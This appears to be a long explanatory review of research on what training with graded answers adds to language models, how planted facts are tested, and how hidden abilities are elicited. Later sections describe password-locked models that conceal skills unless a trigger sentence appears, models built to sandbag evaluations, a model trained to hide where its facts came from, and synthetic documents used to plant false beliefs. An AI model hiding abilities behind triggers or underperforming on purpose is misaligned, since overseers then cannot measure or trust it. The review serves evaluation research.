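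Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *AUXSPEC*. They trained models to read a programming problem and write a formal specification, a precise statement of which outputs are correct. Their 27-billion-weight model trained first on worked examples and then on graded attempts at other problems. They gave the versions from before and after the second stage 256 attempts at each of 300 new problems. The later version solved 33 problems that the earlier one did not, and failed one that the earlier one solved. If the second stage had made no difference, each version would have been equally likely to be the one that solved each of these 34 problems, and the probability of a split this uneven would be about 4 in a billion.

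The earlier version also failed to catch up, solving 85.7% of the problems in 256 attempts while the later version solved 88.2% in eight. The checker again gave partial credit, for example to a specification that compiled but failed a test. In 37% of the groups of attempts at writing specifications, no attempt passed, so the model would have learned nothing from them with pass/fail rewards. Partial credit distinguished better attempts from worse ones in 88% of those groups.

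The earlier version had already trained on worked examples, so the comparison measures what graded answers added to that training. It does not show what the original model could have done. The checks on a specification also rely partly on the judgement of other language models. Two members of the team reviewed 100 accepted specifications and confirmed 90. Some of the 33 gains may therefore be mistakes by the checker, but the error rate would have to be far higher than one in ten to remove the difference.

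### Familiar parts in new combinations

Some experiments control what the model knows beforehand. Yuan and colleagues first taught models individual functions for transforming text, such as f and g, but withheld the combination f(g(x)). *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine the functions, and that they could use this ability in new settings.

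Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied combinations in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player must reach a target using each given number once. For example, 4, 3, 2 and 2 can make 16 as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. They trained Qwen2.5 models on puzzles with three and four numbers. Given 32 attempts, the trained models solved 68% to 75% of puzzles with five numbers and 41% to 45% of those with six.

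Longer puzzles might require only more of the same steps, so the team also removed from training every puzzle built on the pattern A/B + C, including four-number extensions such as A/B + C + D. The smallest model learned to use these patterns anyway. Before training, the models could write such expressions, but they very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times as many attempts as in training.

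Whether this counts as a new ability depends on how one describes it. Before training, the model could already write the expressions, add and divide, but it was at best very weak at knowing when to use a pattern. An overseer who checked only which expressions the model could write would have missed the improvement.

Park and colleagues also recorded which patterns each model used correctly, which shows more about what the model learned than a score does. On four-number puzzles, the smallest model was right 88% of the time when it divided one pair of numbers by another, but only 61% of the time when it divided a single number by an expression containing the other three. In the second pattern, the model has to choose division before it has written the more complicated expression. A similar record in the shop might show that an agent converts cents reliably but makes mistakes when it also has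 to add tax.

### Counting rounds of interaction as well as attempts

An agent that can search or query a database may need several rounds of interaction in a fixed order. To find the nationality of a film's director, it has to find the director's name before it can search for that person. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) therefore extend pass@k to PASS@(k,T), the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each may use at most T rounds. If success rises with T but hardly with k, the agent needs longer attempts more than extra ones.

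Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using graded answers to 200 questions that required searching. They then tested the trained model and the base model on 100 problems of each kind, allowing 64 attempts per problem and up to five searches per attempt.

| Kind of problem | Solved before | Solved after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
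| Two searches, the second depending on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that training expands what the agent can do when one search depends on another. But five gains and one loss are too few to exclude chance. If each of the six changes was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least this uneven would occur with probability

2 × (1 + 6)/2⁶ ≈ 0.22

The gains and losses are the same for independent searches as for dependent ones, although the paper calls the expansion small for the former and substantial for the latter. Pooling the two kinds gives ten gains and two losses. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of about 0.04. This weakly suggests that training helped with searching in general, but it no longer supports a special effect on dependent searches.

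A problem can move between solved and unsolved without any change in the model. If the model's success rate on a problem is 1%, it has about a 47% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, so two such tests of the same model would disagree on that problem about half the time. The three gains and three losses in mathematics, which the training did not cover, may well be due to chance.

The paper has better evidence for another of its results. The team trained a second copy on worked examples of the same 200 questions. On dependent searches, the copy trained on graded answers solved nine problems that the second copy missed, and missed one that the second copy solved. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Practising with grades therefore seems to have worked better than imitating these examples, but the team did only one training run with each method.

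The paper's formal definition of capability has a deeper problem. It places a problem inside a model's "capability boundary" at depth T if

lim PASS@(k,T) > 0 as k → ∞

and says that training expands capability if it brings in a problem from outside. But a language model gives every token some probability above zero. Any correct answer that fits within the length limit therefore has some probability p > 0, perhaps 10⁻⁵⁰, and 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ approaches 1 as k grows. Every such problem lies inside every model's boundary before training starts, so training can never expand it. The limit on searches doesn't help, because an agent that never searches might guess the director's nationality.

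Many systems rule out some tokens. Yue and colleagues, for instance, let the models choose only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. This made some answers impossible, but changing that setting could make them possible without any training.

Li and Liu propose a more useful idea, "accessible support", which is the set of outputs a model can practically produce within a limited budget of attempts and search. Training elicits a capability if it makes outputs within this set more reliable, and creates one if it expands the set. Whether a capability counts as elicited or created therefore depends on the budget. A problem the model solves once in 1,000 attempts will usually go unsolved in 64 attempts but be solved in 10,000. Anyone who claims that a model "couldn't do it before" should therefore report the number of attempts, the prompt and the tools. Even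 then, a few demonstrations in the prompt may bring out an ability that repeated attempts missed.

### Training with meaningless grades

A model may improve after training on graded answers without having learned from the grades. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues found that random rewards, and even rewards that favoured wrong answers, could improve a model's reasoning under certain conditions.

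Any experiment on learning from feedback can include a control, in which the overseer trains a second copy of the model with grades decided by coin tosses and keeps everything else the same. Suppose accuracy rises from 20% to 60% with real grades and to 35% on average with random ones. The content of the grades then accounts for 25 of the 40 points gained, and the other 15 would have come without any information about which answers were right.

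Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) review two explanations for these gains in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. Shao and colleagues suggested that a detail of the training method favours whatever the model already tends to do, though others dispute this. Yan and colleagues blamed data contamination, meaning that the test problems had already appeared in the model's training text. On that view, the random rewards only helped the model recall answers it had memorised.

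To test the contamination explanation, Mao and colleagues used newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model could not have memorised. The model was OLMo-2, an open model whose developers have published copies from many stages of its training. They took one copy from the end of its general training on web text and another from slightly later, after training had begun on more carefully chosen, task-focused text. They then trained both copies on the same attempts and the same random rewards, with 16 runs for each combination.

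| Copy that trained | Source of the attempts | Accuracy before | Average gain (points) | Accuracy in the best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier copy | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Later | Earlier copy | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Earlier | Later copy | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later copy | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later copy improved more even though the attempts and rewards were identical, so the difference must come from what was already in its weights. Memorised answers can't explain gains on new problems, but practice with similar problems might.

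The best of the 16 runs is a misleading control, despite its impressive results, because the team had to mark every run against the right answers to find it. That brings back the information that the random rewards had left out. The fair comparison uses the average across runs, and even on average, the later copy's accuracy roughly doubled when it trained on its own attempts.

In another experiment, the team replaced the questions with random tokens. One copy of OLMo-2 started at 20.5% accuracy. When the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs reached 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. The wording of the task may therefore be enough to bring out useful behaviour, which random rewards then sometimes reinforce by chance.

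Grades can also carry the wrong information. If people's approval is the reward, training makes whatever they approve of more likely, which can include persuasive explanations of wrong answers. The approval rate may then rise without the work improving, so the overseer has to measure accuracy independently of the people who gave the approval.

### Recalling facts the model already had

Factual questions offer a clearer case of training that improves access to knowledge a model already has stored. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three models to answer such questions without looking anything up or writing out their reasoning. The researchers removed every test question about a fact that appeared in the training questions, so a model that improved on the test could not have learned the tested facts during this training.

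Accuracy rose by about 27% on average relative to its starting level. On one set of questions, Llama 3.1 8B went from 30% to 46%. Another language model graded the answers, so the team checked whether the trained models had learned to exploit the grader's weaknesses. In a sample of 200 answers, the grader's agreement with human annotators rose from 89% before training to 95% after, and it accepted no answer that they rejected.

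With one or two attempts, the trained models often did as well as the untrained ones did with 16 or 32, and by 256 attempts most of the gap had closed. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics. But the untrained models' right answers were hard to pick out, since taking the most common of 32 answers improved accuracy only slightly. Training thus made the models more likely to give the right answer first, although they already contained the facts.

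The team also looked at questions the untrained models had got wrong when they always chose the most likely token. Training fixed about 52% of these errors where 9 to 16 of 128 random attempts had been right, and about 84% where at least 65 had been right. It fixed 6% to 13% even where none had been right.

Training questions that the model never answered correctly in 128 attempts were especially useful. They made up about 18% of the training data, but a model trained on them alone achieved about 83% of the full gain. A correct answer with a 0.5% chance per attempt is missing from 128 attempts about 53% of the time, but it can still appear later in training, and the rewards then make it more likely. An overseer who took "0 out of 128" to mean that the model didn't know the answer would have discarded these questions.

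Training made little difference on SimpleQA, a set of very hard questions that the untrained models answered correctly only about 4% to 5% of the time.

### More reliable steps or a new skill

Several attempts to reconcile these findings look at the separate steps of a solution. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, start from the case of a problem with five steps, each of which a model gets right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, the model solves the whole problem with probability

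0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024

and has only about a 27% chance of a single success in 128 attempts. If training raises each step to 70%, the probability becomes 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, and success within 128 attempts is practically certain. The problem now looks like one that only the trained model can solve, although all that changed was the reliability of steps it could already do.

The team trained models only on single operations in invented systems of algebra, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. The success rate on a chain correlated closely with the product of the success rates for its steps (0.69 to 0.96). The team describes the result as a new capability, but someone who counts each step as a separate ability could call it better selection. A gain that persists at 256 attempts therefore doesn't show whether a model has learned a new method.

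He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained models to insert and delete items in lists and other data structures. Models that practised one operation at a time often got better at single operations, but the improvement did not reliably carry over to sequences. Models that practised sequences improved on those and generally did as well on single operations. The product rule assumes that a step succeeds as often within a chain as it does alone. That may not hold in these tasks, because each operation has to start from the result of the previous ones and the model also has to switch between kinds of operation.

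Qu proposes taking two measurements before training: how often the model produces a complete solution, and how often it gets each step right when someone sets up that step for it. If both are high, training should mainly make the model more reliable. If the model lacks some of the steps, it probably needs to be taught them first. Some models can do every step but almost never complete a solution. Qu found that such models could fail to improve at all under pass/fail rewards, because they never produced a complete solution to reward. After a modest amount of training on worked examples of combining steps, the same kind of reinforcement learning produced large gains. These experiments used artificial tasks and three small models, but they fit the other results. The base models that caught up in mathematics already produced complete solutions occasionally, while the model that learned Manufactoria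 needed partial credit to get started.

An overseer can make the same measurements in the shop. Suppose that finding a price takes four steps: choosing the right table, finding the item, reading the unit and converting the amount. If the old copy gets each step right 60% of the time and the new copy 90%, then by the product rule the old copy should find the right price 13% of the time and the new copy 66%. If the measured rates are close to these, more reliable steps are enough to explain the gain. If the old copy was already right on 90% of the separate steps but still found only 13% of prices, the new copy has learned to combine the steps.

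## Testing facts deliberately taught to a model

Researchers still disagree about training on graded answers, largely because they can't tell exactly what a base model had already learned. An experimenter can avoid this problem by deliberately teaching the model an invented or altered fact, called a planted fact. The experimenter then knows what the training text contained and which answers would show that the model had absorbed it. If the fact is invented, a copy of the model that wasn't taught it could only have guessed those answers.

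### Making sure the fact is new

Invented names give the strongest guarantee that a model doesn't already know a fact, because no text about them existed before the experiment. Researchers who use real facts have to show that the model doesn't know them, and the date of an event is a poor guide. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) asked a model about the space company Rocket Lab's missions before training it on them. The model got none of the 35 missions after 2024 right, but it also got none of the 14 from earlier years. It scored 21.4% on Formula One winners before training, but guessing explains that score because the 28 races had only five different winners.

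A model that fails to state a real fact may still know it. Yang and colleagues, for example, trained models to give some answers that had not appeared in 128 attempts. Even a fact that is certainly new to the model may be easy to guess. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted false reports about events after the model's training data ended. A copy of the model that was not trained on these reports often favoured the false version anyway, because the real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime, were so surprising. The experimenter therefore needs the untrained copy's score on every question.

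*SynthWorlds* (2025) uses invented names to measure how much a model's existing knowledge helps it answer questions. It has two collections of documents with the same structure, one about real things and one that replaces their names with invented ones. The questions require the same reasoning in both, so a higher score on the real collection comes from what the model already knew.

### Seven tests for one planted fact

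Suppose the shop's overseer trains a model on documents in which Quillmar, an invented supplier, lists its prices in whole cents. The overseer then trains it on newer documents in which Quillmar has switched to tenths of a cent and is the only supplier to use that unit. Other documents mention that Quillmar makes the Dorrin lamp.

| Test | Question or task | Successful result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | What unit does Quillmar use in its price lists? | Tenths of a cent |
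| Paraphrase | How should I read the numbers Quillmar sends us? | As tenths of a cent |
| Reversed question | Which supplier quotes prices in tenths of a cent? | Quillmar |
| Two-step inference | What unit does the Dorrin lamp's maker use? | Tenths of a cent |
| Decision | Write a program to import Quillmar's price list | The program turns 45500 into $45.50 |
| Challenge | Are you sure? I think they use dollars. | The model keeps its answer |
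| Old answer | Does Quillmar still use whole cents? | No |

The model should answer each question several times, each time in a new conversation and without notes. The overseer also gives the questions to two untrained copies, one with nothing in its context, as a baseline, and one with the documents in its context. If the copy with the documents can't answer a question, the trained model's failure on that question may have nothing to do with the training.

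The overseer should also ask about a supplier that still uses whole cents, because a new fact can affect unrelated answers. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* calls this effect priming and reports that its strength depends on how probable the fact's key words were before training. Two changes to the training method reduced unwanted priming by 50% to 95%, and the models still learned the new fact.

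### Reciting a fact and using it

Direct recall is the easiest of these tests to pass and reveals the least about what the model can do with the fact. *FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) used OpenAI's and Google's commercial services for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on the customer's own examples. One set of examples described 25 invented people. After 30 passes through the questions and answers about them, OpenAI's models could repeat the answers almost perfectly.

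The models did much worse when they had to use the same facts. For example, a model that had learned that Zihipel weighs 189 pounds had to say whether Zihipel weighs more than 150. GPT-4o mini improved the most on such questions, from 38% to 45%, which is still below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. No model improved at comparing two people's weights.

OpenAI's models did well on reworded questions about recent news, so they had learned more than the wording. Wu and colleagues also changed the year in questions to a future one, so that the model should have declined to answer. Every model did poorly on these, so the models had not learned when their answers applied.

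Test results also depend on how the facts were taught. Jan, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Data Doping or True Intelligence?*, taught models the same 126 facts about events of 2024 in four ways, including answering questions about them and translating them from French into English. Llama 3.2 3B correctly answered 61% of direct questions after the question-answering training but only 12% after the translation training. On questions that required it to apply the facts, it scored 30% and 12% respectively.

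The applied questions may be harder even for a model that has every fact, so the drop from 61% to 30% doesn't necessarily mean that half the knowledge was unusable. To measure this difficulty, Jan and colleagues would have had to put the facts in the context of a model that hadn't been trained on them and ask it the same questions.

### Recognising a fact before being able to state it

A model may be able to confirm a fact it can't produce. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, studied this with 150 invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight open models on ten differently worded sentences per fact. After each pass through the sentences, they asked the models to name the cure and to say whether a suggested cure was right. Half of the suggestions were wrong, so a model that always said yes would score 50%.

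All eight models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. At some points, recognition was well above 50% while production was still near zero. The usual measure of training progress, how well the model predicts the training text, did not reveal this gap. When the team continued training on unrelated facts, production collapsed, while recognition fell more slowly and levelled off higher. An overseer who tests retention with yes-or-no questions could therefore conclude that a model has retained a fact it can no longer state.

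The gap also appears in large commercial models, although nobody outside the companies knows exactly what text they trained on. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. It accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time, an average of 84%. These figures exaggerate the gap, because guessing helps much more with yes-or-no questions. If a model knows a share q of the answers and tosses a coin for the rest, then

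q + (1 − q)/2 = 0.84

which gives q = 0.68. On that assumption, the gap is between 68% and 50%.

Some tests don't require the model to write an answer. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026) show a model the start of a passage and compare the probabilities it assigns to a true and a false continuation. The test needs so little compute that it can be repeated throughout training. But they acknowledge that a model can assign a higher probability to the true statement and still write something else when it answers freely.

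### When the old answer survives

Davidson and colleagues then replaced the answers in the training sentences and continued training. The models switched to producing the new answers and almost stopped producing the old ones. But when asked whether each answer was right, they said yes to both the old and the new. An overseer who asked only "What is the cure?" would have missed that the models still accepted the old answers.

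Accepting both answers can be reasonable, since a disease can have two cures and nothing in the new sentences ruled out the old answer. For a cleaner test, the overseer should plant a fact that allows only one answer at a time, such as the unit used in a price list. The overseer could then test whether explicitly withdrawing the old answer helps by training one copy of the model on documents that do so and another on documents that only give the new answer.

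Some updates remove the old answer without establishing the new one. *MMKU-Bench* (2026), a test of models that process both images and text, changed an animal's habitat from Canada to Germany. Under several training methods, models then answered "South America". Testers therefore need to check both that the model no longer gives the old answer and that it gives the new one.

### Reversed questions

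In 2023, Berglund and colleagues trained models on statements of the form "A is B" and found that the models failed to answer questions that started from B. They called this the reversal curse. For example, if the training text always gave an invented celebrity's name before a description, the model could not produce the name from the description. The result became a standard example of how narrowly models learn from training.

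In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash. They compared the probabilities the model gave to the right name and to three wrong ones. After training, the model chose the right name almost 0% of the time, although guessing would give 25%, because some other celebrities' names had come after their descriptions in training and the model always gave those names higher probabilities, whatever the description. The near-zero score therefore reflects a bias towards certain names as well as a failure to reverse the facts.

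The same model answered nearly every reversed question correctly when the whole training set was in its context. It could therefore make the inference, but had difficulty doing so from facts stored in its weights.

Later work has also narrowed the claim in other ways. Lampinen and colleagues found that training alone produced some correct reversals when the facts belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge. A model that has read "birds include eagles" may work out that eagles are birds from other statements, such as "eagles have wings". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) examines why the curse is weaker in models that learn by filling in hidden words instead of always predicting the next one.

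Swapping A and B doesn't always give a valid question, according to the same analysis. "Quillmar uses tenths of a cent" does not imply that a supplier using tenths of a cent is Quillmar. The reversed question in the table is fair only because the documents say that no other supplier uses that unit. Without that statement, a confident answer of "Quillmar" would be unjustified.

### Linking several facts

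The Dorrin lamp question requires two facts that the model learned separately. Shah, Ghazi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Robustly Acquire New Knowledge?*, built a test called RANK from networks of invented facts, with questions that require chains of different lengths. Models trained only on the individual facts failed completely on questions that required more than one. Models given the facts in context instead did worse as the chains grew longer and the number of facts increased. With more varied training data, however, the trained models changed abruptly from memorising facts to answering new kinds of question.

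*ImplicitHop* (2026) found that recent models can be much worse at answering questions from memory than from facts in the prompt. It tested three models, from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, with written reasoning switched off. When the prompt gave the facts under invented names, all three correctly answered at least 94% of questions with up to three links. When they had to recall real facts, they correctly answered 37% to 64% of questions with two links and at most 12% of those with four or more. The models knew every individual fact, so missing knowledge can't explain the failures.

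Switching off the reasoning makes this a test of whether a model can combine facts without writing anything down. If the agent can write "Quillmar makes the Dorrin lamp" before it answers, it can split the two-step question into two easier ones. The shop's overseer should allow written reasoning in the test if the agent will be able to use it at work. The overseer should also ask about each fact separately, because a wrong answer to the combined question is evidence of trouble combining the facts only if the agent knows both.

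A right answer can also mislead. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) found that models can learn to link facts internally, but only with a lot of training data. The training set contained both the facts and questions that combined them. If Quillmar's training documents include such questions, the two-step test partly measures the model's practice at answering them.

### Facts in context and facts in the weights

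Results on the reversed and two-step questions suggest that models use a fact more flexibly when it is in their context than after training on it. Lampinen and colleagues tested this more broadly with a fictional system of 110 categories of animals and objects. They took its structure from the real world but replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words, so "dogs are mammals" became "gruds are abmes". They trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on 2,200 short articles about these categories and compared it with a copy that had not been trained on the articles but had a selection of them in its context.

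The copy with the articles in context did better overall. Its advantage was small on reworded statements and larger on reversals and on inferences that combined two statements. It was minimal for categories about which the articles gave only one fact, where both copies did poorly. The copy with the articles in context did better even though Lampinen and colleagues gave it only about an eighth of the documents in the largest sets. They limited the number because models do worse when the context is very long.

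They then narrowed the gap by having a model with the documents in its context write rephrasings, reversals and further inferences, which they added to the training data. The trained model improved greatly and in many cases did better than the copy with the documents in context. So a model can answer such questions from its weights if the training data states more of what follows from the facts.

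This affects how the overseer should interpret the tests. If the added text includes "The supplier that uses tenths of a cent is Quillmar", the reversed question tests direct recall. The overseer has to search the training data for each test's answer, and keep some consequences of the fact out of that data.

The comparison also matters when an overseer moves a lesson from a note into the weights. While the note is in its context, an agent may be able to reverse the fact (infer "B is A" from "A is B") and combine it with others. After training on the note replaces having it in context, the agent may lose those abilities, even if it can still recite the fact.

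### How deeply a model holds a planted fact

Slocum and colleagues combined several of these tests into a measure of "belief depth", the degree to which a planted fact behaves like knowledge from the model's original training. They looked at three properties:

- Generality: whether the model uses the fact in related tasks. After learning that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, does it write code for a smart oven accordingly? Does the fact affect its estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs?
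- Robustness: whether the model keeps to the fact when it has to criticise a text that states it, when a prompt says that its training contained something false, or when another model argues against it for four turns.
- Internal similarity: whether the model's internal states for the planted statement resemble those for true statements, according to a probe.

Researchers compared three ways to plant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, ranging from plausible news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The first was a persuasive prompt, the best of 20 written by another model. The second, AlphaEdit, directly changes the weights associated with particular statements. For the third, synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model wrote 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents that presented the fact as true. The researchers then trained Llama on a mix of these and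 an equal number of ordinary web pages.

Only training on documents did well on all three properties. The prompted model used the facts in related tasks but often gave them up when challenged. The model edited with AlphaEdit couldn't use the facts consistently. The model trained on documents used most of the facts and defended them in debate, except for some that contradicted basic knowledge. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning didn't reliably weaken the planted facts.

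The exceptions show why an overseer needs to ask more than one kind of question. The model trained on the false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. An overseer who ran only one of these tests would have wrongly predicted the result of the other.

The results of the internal measurements also depended on the test. A standard probe generally classed claims as true whether they were given in a prompt or taught through documents, unless they were blatantly false. Slocum and colleagues also trained stricter probes on a smaller model to find any consistent difference between planted falsehoods and true statements. These probes detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones taught through documents. Detecting a planted falsehood this way doesn't prove that the model treats it as false.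 The invented documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probes may have detected the effect of those words instead.

A high robustness score has a drawback for an overseer. The planted facts were false, so the models that scored highest were the ones that resisted correct arguments against them. Suppose Quillmar goes back to whole cents and the agent keeps defending tenths. The lesson would count as deep by this measure, but the shop needs the agent to drop it. The challenge in the table should therefore come in two versions, one that only expresses doubt and one that presents a new document from the supplier.

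### Naming the source and training to the test

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) treats whether a model's output cites a fact's source as another sign of where the fact is stored. An answer counts as a success only if it follows the planted fact and neither the answer nor the written reasoning cites the prompt as the source. An untrained Qwen3-8B succeeded on 9% of simple questions about facts in its prompt. It often followed the facts, but nearly always cited the prompt as their source.

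They then trained the model on documents about thousands of false facts, placing each document's fact before it in a marked part of the prompt. They wanted the model to treat any fact in that part as its own knowledge. After training on 10,000 facts, it succeeded on 86% of questions about new facts. However, the model was still easier to persuade to abandon a fact than models trained only on documents about that fact.

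Next, they used reinforcement learning to reward the model for following the fact without mentioning its source. Its score rose further and on some tests matched that of the models trained on a single fact. But Sutradhar and Roger warn that the score is harder to trust after this training, because the reward was almost the same as the test. The model may have learned to stop mentioning the prompt without treating the fact any differently, so they examined its internal states and found no sign that it was treating the facts as false.

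The shop could create the same problem by accident. If the overseer rewards the agent for answers that don't mention a saved note, an answer that leaves the note out is no longer evidence that the agent can do without it. Removing the note and asking again is a better test, because the agent can't pass it by changing how it describes its sources. In ordinary use, the shop should prefer an agent that names its source, so that staff can check the source.

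### From documents to corrections

Most of these experiments taught facts through documents or prepared questions and answers. None had a model attempt a problem, make a mistake and then learn from a correction. They therefore show how to test whether a model has learned a stated fact, but give only indirect evidence about what it learns when someone corrects its work.

One difference is the amount of text. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents to plant a single fact, while the overseer in the shop wrote one sentence about the lamp. An agent trained on that one exchange might retain much less, or apply the lesson only to lamps.

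The kind of lesson may matter more. A correction to problem-solving often teaches a procedure, such as checking the unit before reporting a price, and a model can follow a procedure without being able to state it. Lampinen and colleagues ran preliminary experiments with an invented procedure for transforming mathematical expressions, similar to taking a derivative. They taught models some combinations of its rules and tested them on others. As with facts, models generally did better with the examples in context than after training on them, especially when there were few examples. But the researchers had to use different tests from those for facts, and different factors seemed to drive the results.

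An overseer could combine the two kinds of experiment by planting a convention that the agent can discover only through feedback. Suppose an invented database uses the code "Q7" to mark prices given in tenths of a cent, and nothing in the context explains the code. The overseer trains one copy of the model on exchanges in which it works on prices and receives corrections. A second copy trains on documents that explain the code. A third trains on the same exchanges as the first, but with corrections that concern only the layout of the answer.

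All three copies are then tested on reading new prices and explaining what "Q7" means, with no corrections or documents in their context. If the first copy reads the prices correctly but can't explain the code, it has learned a procedure that a test of direct recall would miss. If the second explains the code but misreads the prices, it has learned a statement without learning to apply it. If the third reads the prices as well as the first, the corrections about the unit were not needed for the improvement.

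## Testing for abilities that ordinary use does not show

If the copy that trained on corrections misreads a "Q7" price, the corrections may have taught it nothing about the code, or it may have learned what the code means but failed for another reason, such as a confusing question. To find out which, the overseer has to try other ways of eliciting the ability. Further training is the most powerful way, but its results are the hardest to interpret because it can also teach the ability the overseer is looking for.

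### Why failure is weak evidence of inability

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt gets the model to show it, where a reasonable prompt is one that doesn't supply the ability itself. If the task is to translate single words from French, a prompt that asks the model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French dictionary is not. Under this definition, it is hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because somebody may still find a prompt that works.

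Rewording a question can sometimes reveal an ability that the original wording did not. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports cases where models got a question wrong as originally written but right in at least one paraphrase. The gap between the questions models reliably got right and those they got right in at least one wording was widest for models of middling accuracy, but it was still visible for very accurate ones. Part of such a gap can be luck, since each new wording gives the model another chance to answer correctly.

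An agent may also fail to show an ability because it lacks a tool or runs out of time. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* notes that many additions, such as carefully written prompts and external tools, can improve a model after training. Standard tests limit how much computing an agent may use. The AI Security Institute found that raising this limit changes an agent's measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve, and how fast the field appears to be advancing.

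A model may give a worse answer than it could. Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. A model may also underperform deliberately. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), evaluators often failed to detect this in models built to do it.

### From better prompts to further training

An overseer who wants to know whether the agent can read "Q7" prices would normally start with the cheapest methods:

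- Prompting: the overseer rewords the question, states the task precisely and adds worked examples that don't involve "Q7".
- Removing refusals: some models decline tasks they could do, so developers often test a "helpful-only" version, which they have not trained to refuse.
- Tools: the agent gets a calculator and access to the database, but no document that explains the code.
- More attempts and more time: the overseer lets the agent try repeatedly and records the number of attempts.
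- Further training: the overseer trains a copy on examples of the task, then tests it on new ones.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* divides methods for eliciting capabilities into two kinds. The first is prompting a helpful-only model, along with any software built around it. This is convenient because developers can test many capabilities with the same model. The second is fine-tuning a model for the capability being tested, which takes more work but may succeed where every prompt has failed.

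### Models with a deliberately hidden ability

To find out how well further training works as a test, researchers need models that have an ability they don't show. Few natural examples are known, so Greenblatt and colleagues made some in 2024. They called them password-locked models and built them in three steps:

1. They trained a small model, usually Pythia-1B, to imitate good answers. It remained poor at the tasks, so it could supply realistic weak answers.
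2. They trained a larger model, with about seven billion weights, to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate the small model otherwise.
3. They trained this locked model further on demonstrations of good answers, without the password, and tested it on new problems, also without the password.

The password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the problem. In the second step, most examples with weak answers contained a wrong password, such as a remark about swordfish, so the model had to learn to respond to the right one.

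The main tasks were programming, mathematics, explaining the mistake in a piece of code, and answering multiple-choice questions on many subjects (MMLU). The team used 10% of the problems to train the small model, 40% to lock the larger one, 30% for demonstrations and 20% for the final test, so the demonstrations never contained the answer to a test problem.

On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries much less information than a whole program. On code mistakes, the models improved quickly but stayed well below the level they reached with the password. The team trained on each single demonstration at least 256 times and chose the number of repetitions that gave the best test results, so the figures are slightly optimistic.

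Training on demonstrations from one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others, and models locked on both programming and mathematics improved at one after demonstrations of the other. This held even when each area had its own password. On MMLU, the recovery varied by subject.

### When good demonstrations are missing

Good demonstrations may not exist if a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people testing it. To study this case, Greenblatt and colleagues also trained locked models on answers from Llama 7B, which were often wrong. The locked models then performed better than Llama 7B but often far worse than they did with the password, however many examples they were trained on. An overseer who had only these demonstrations would have underestimated the models.

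The team then tried training with no demonstrations, using only a checker that marked answers right or wrong. In the simplest version, a locked model wrote solutions to 640 problems, the team trained it on the best 64, and the cycle repeated 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining code mistakes, as long as the model's weak answers were sometimes right. It worked less well in mathematics, where the model imitating Pythia-1B almost never produced a correct solution. It failed when the model had learned to output random tokens unless given the password, because there were then no correct answers to reward.

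These results may be too optimistic for abilities that nobody hid on purpose. The larger model had practised the good answers during locking, so they may have been unusually easy to bring back. In a separate experiment, very small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked afterwards. Real models may also never produce the partly successful attempts that training with a checker needs.

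### Bringing out an ability or teaching it

Greenblatt and colleagues could confirm that a locked model had the ability by giving it the password. An overseer with an ordinary model has no password, so if the agent reads "Q7" prices correctly after training on 50 examples, the overseer can't tell from that result whether it already knew the code or learned it from the examples.

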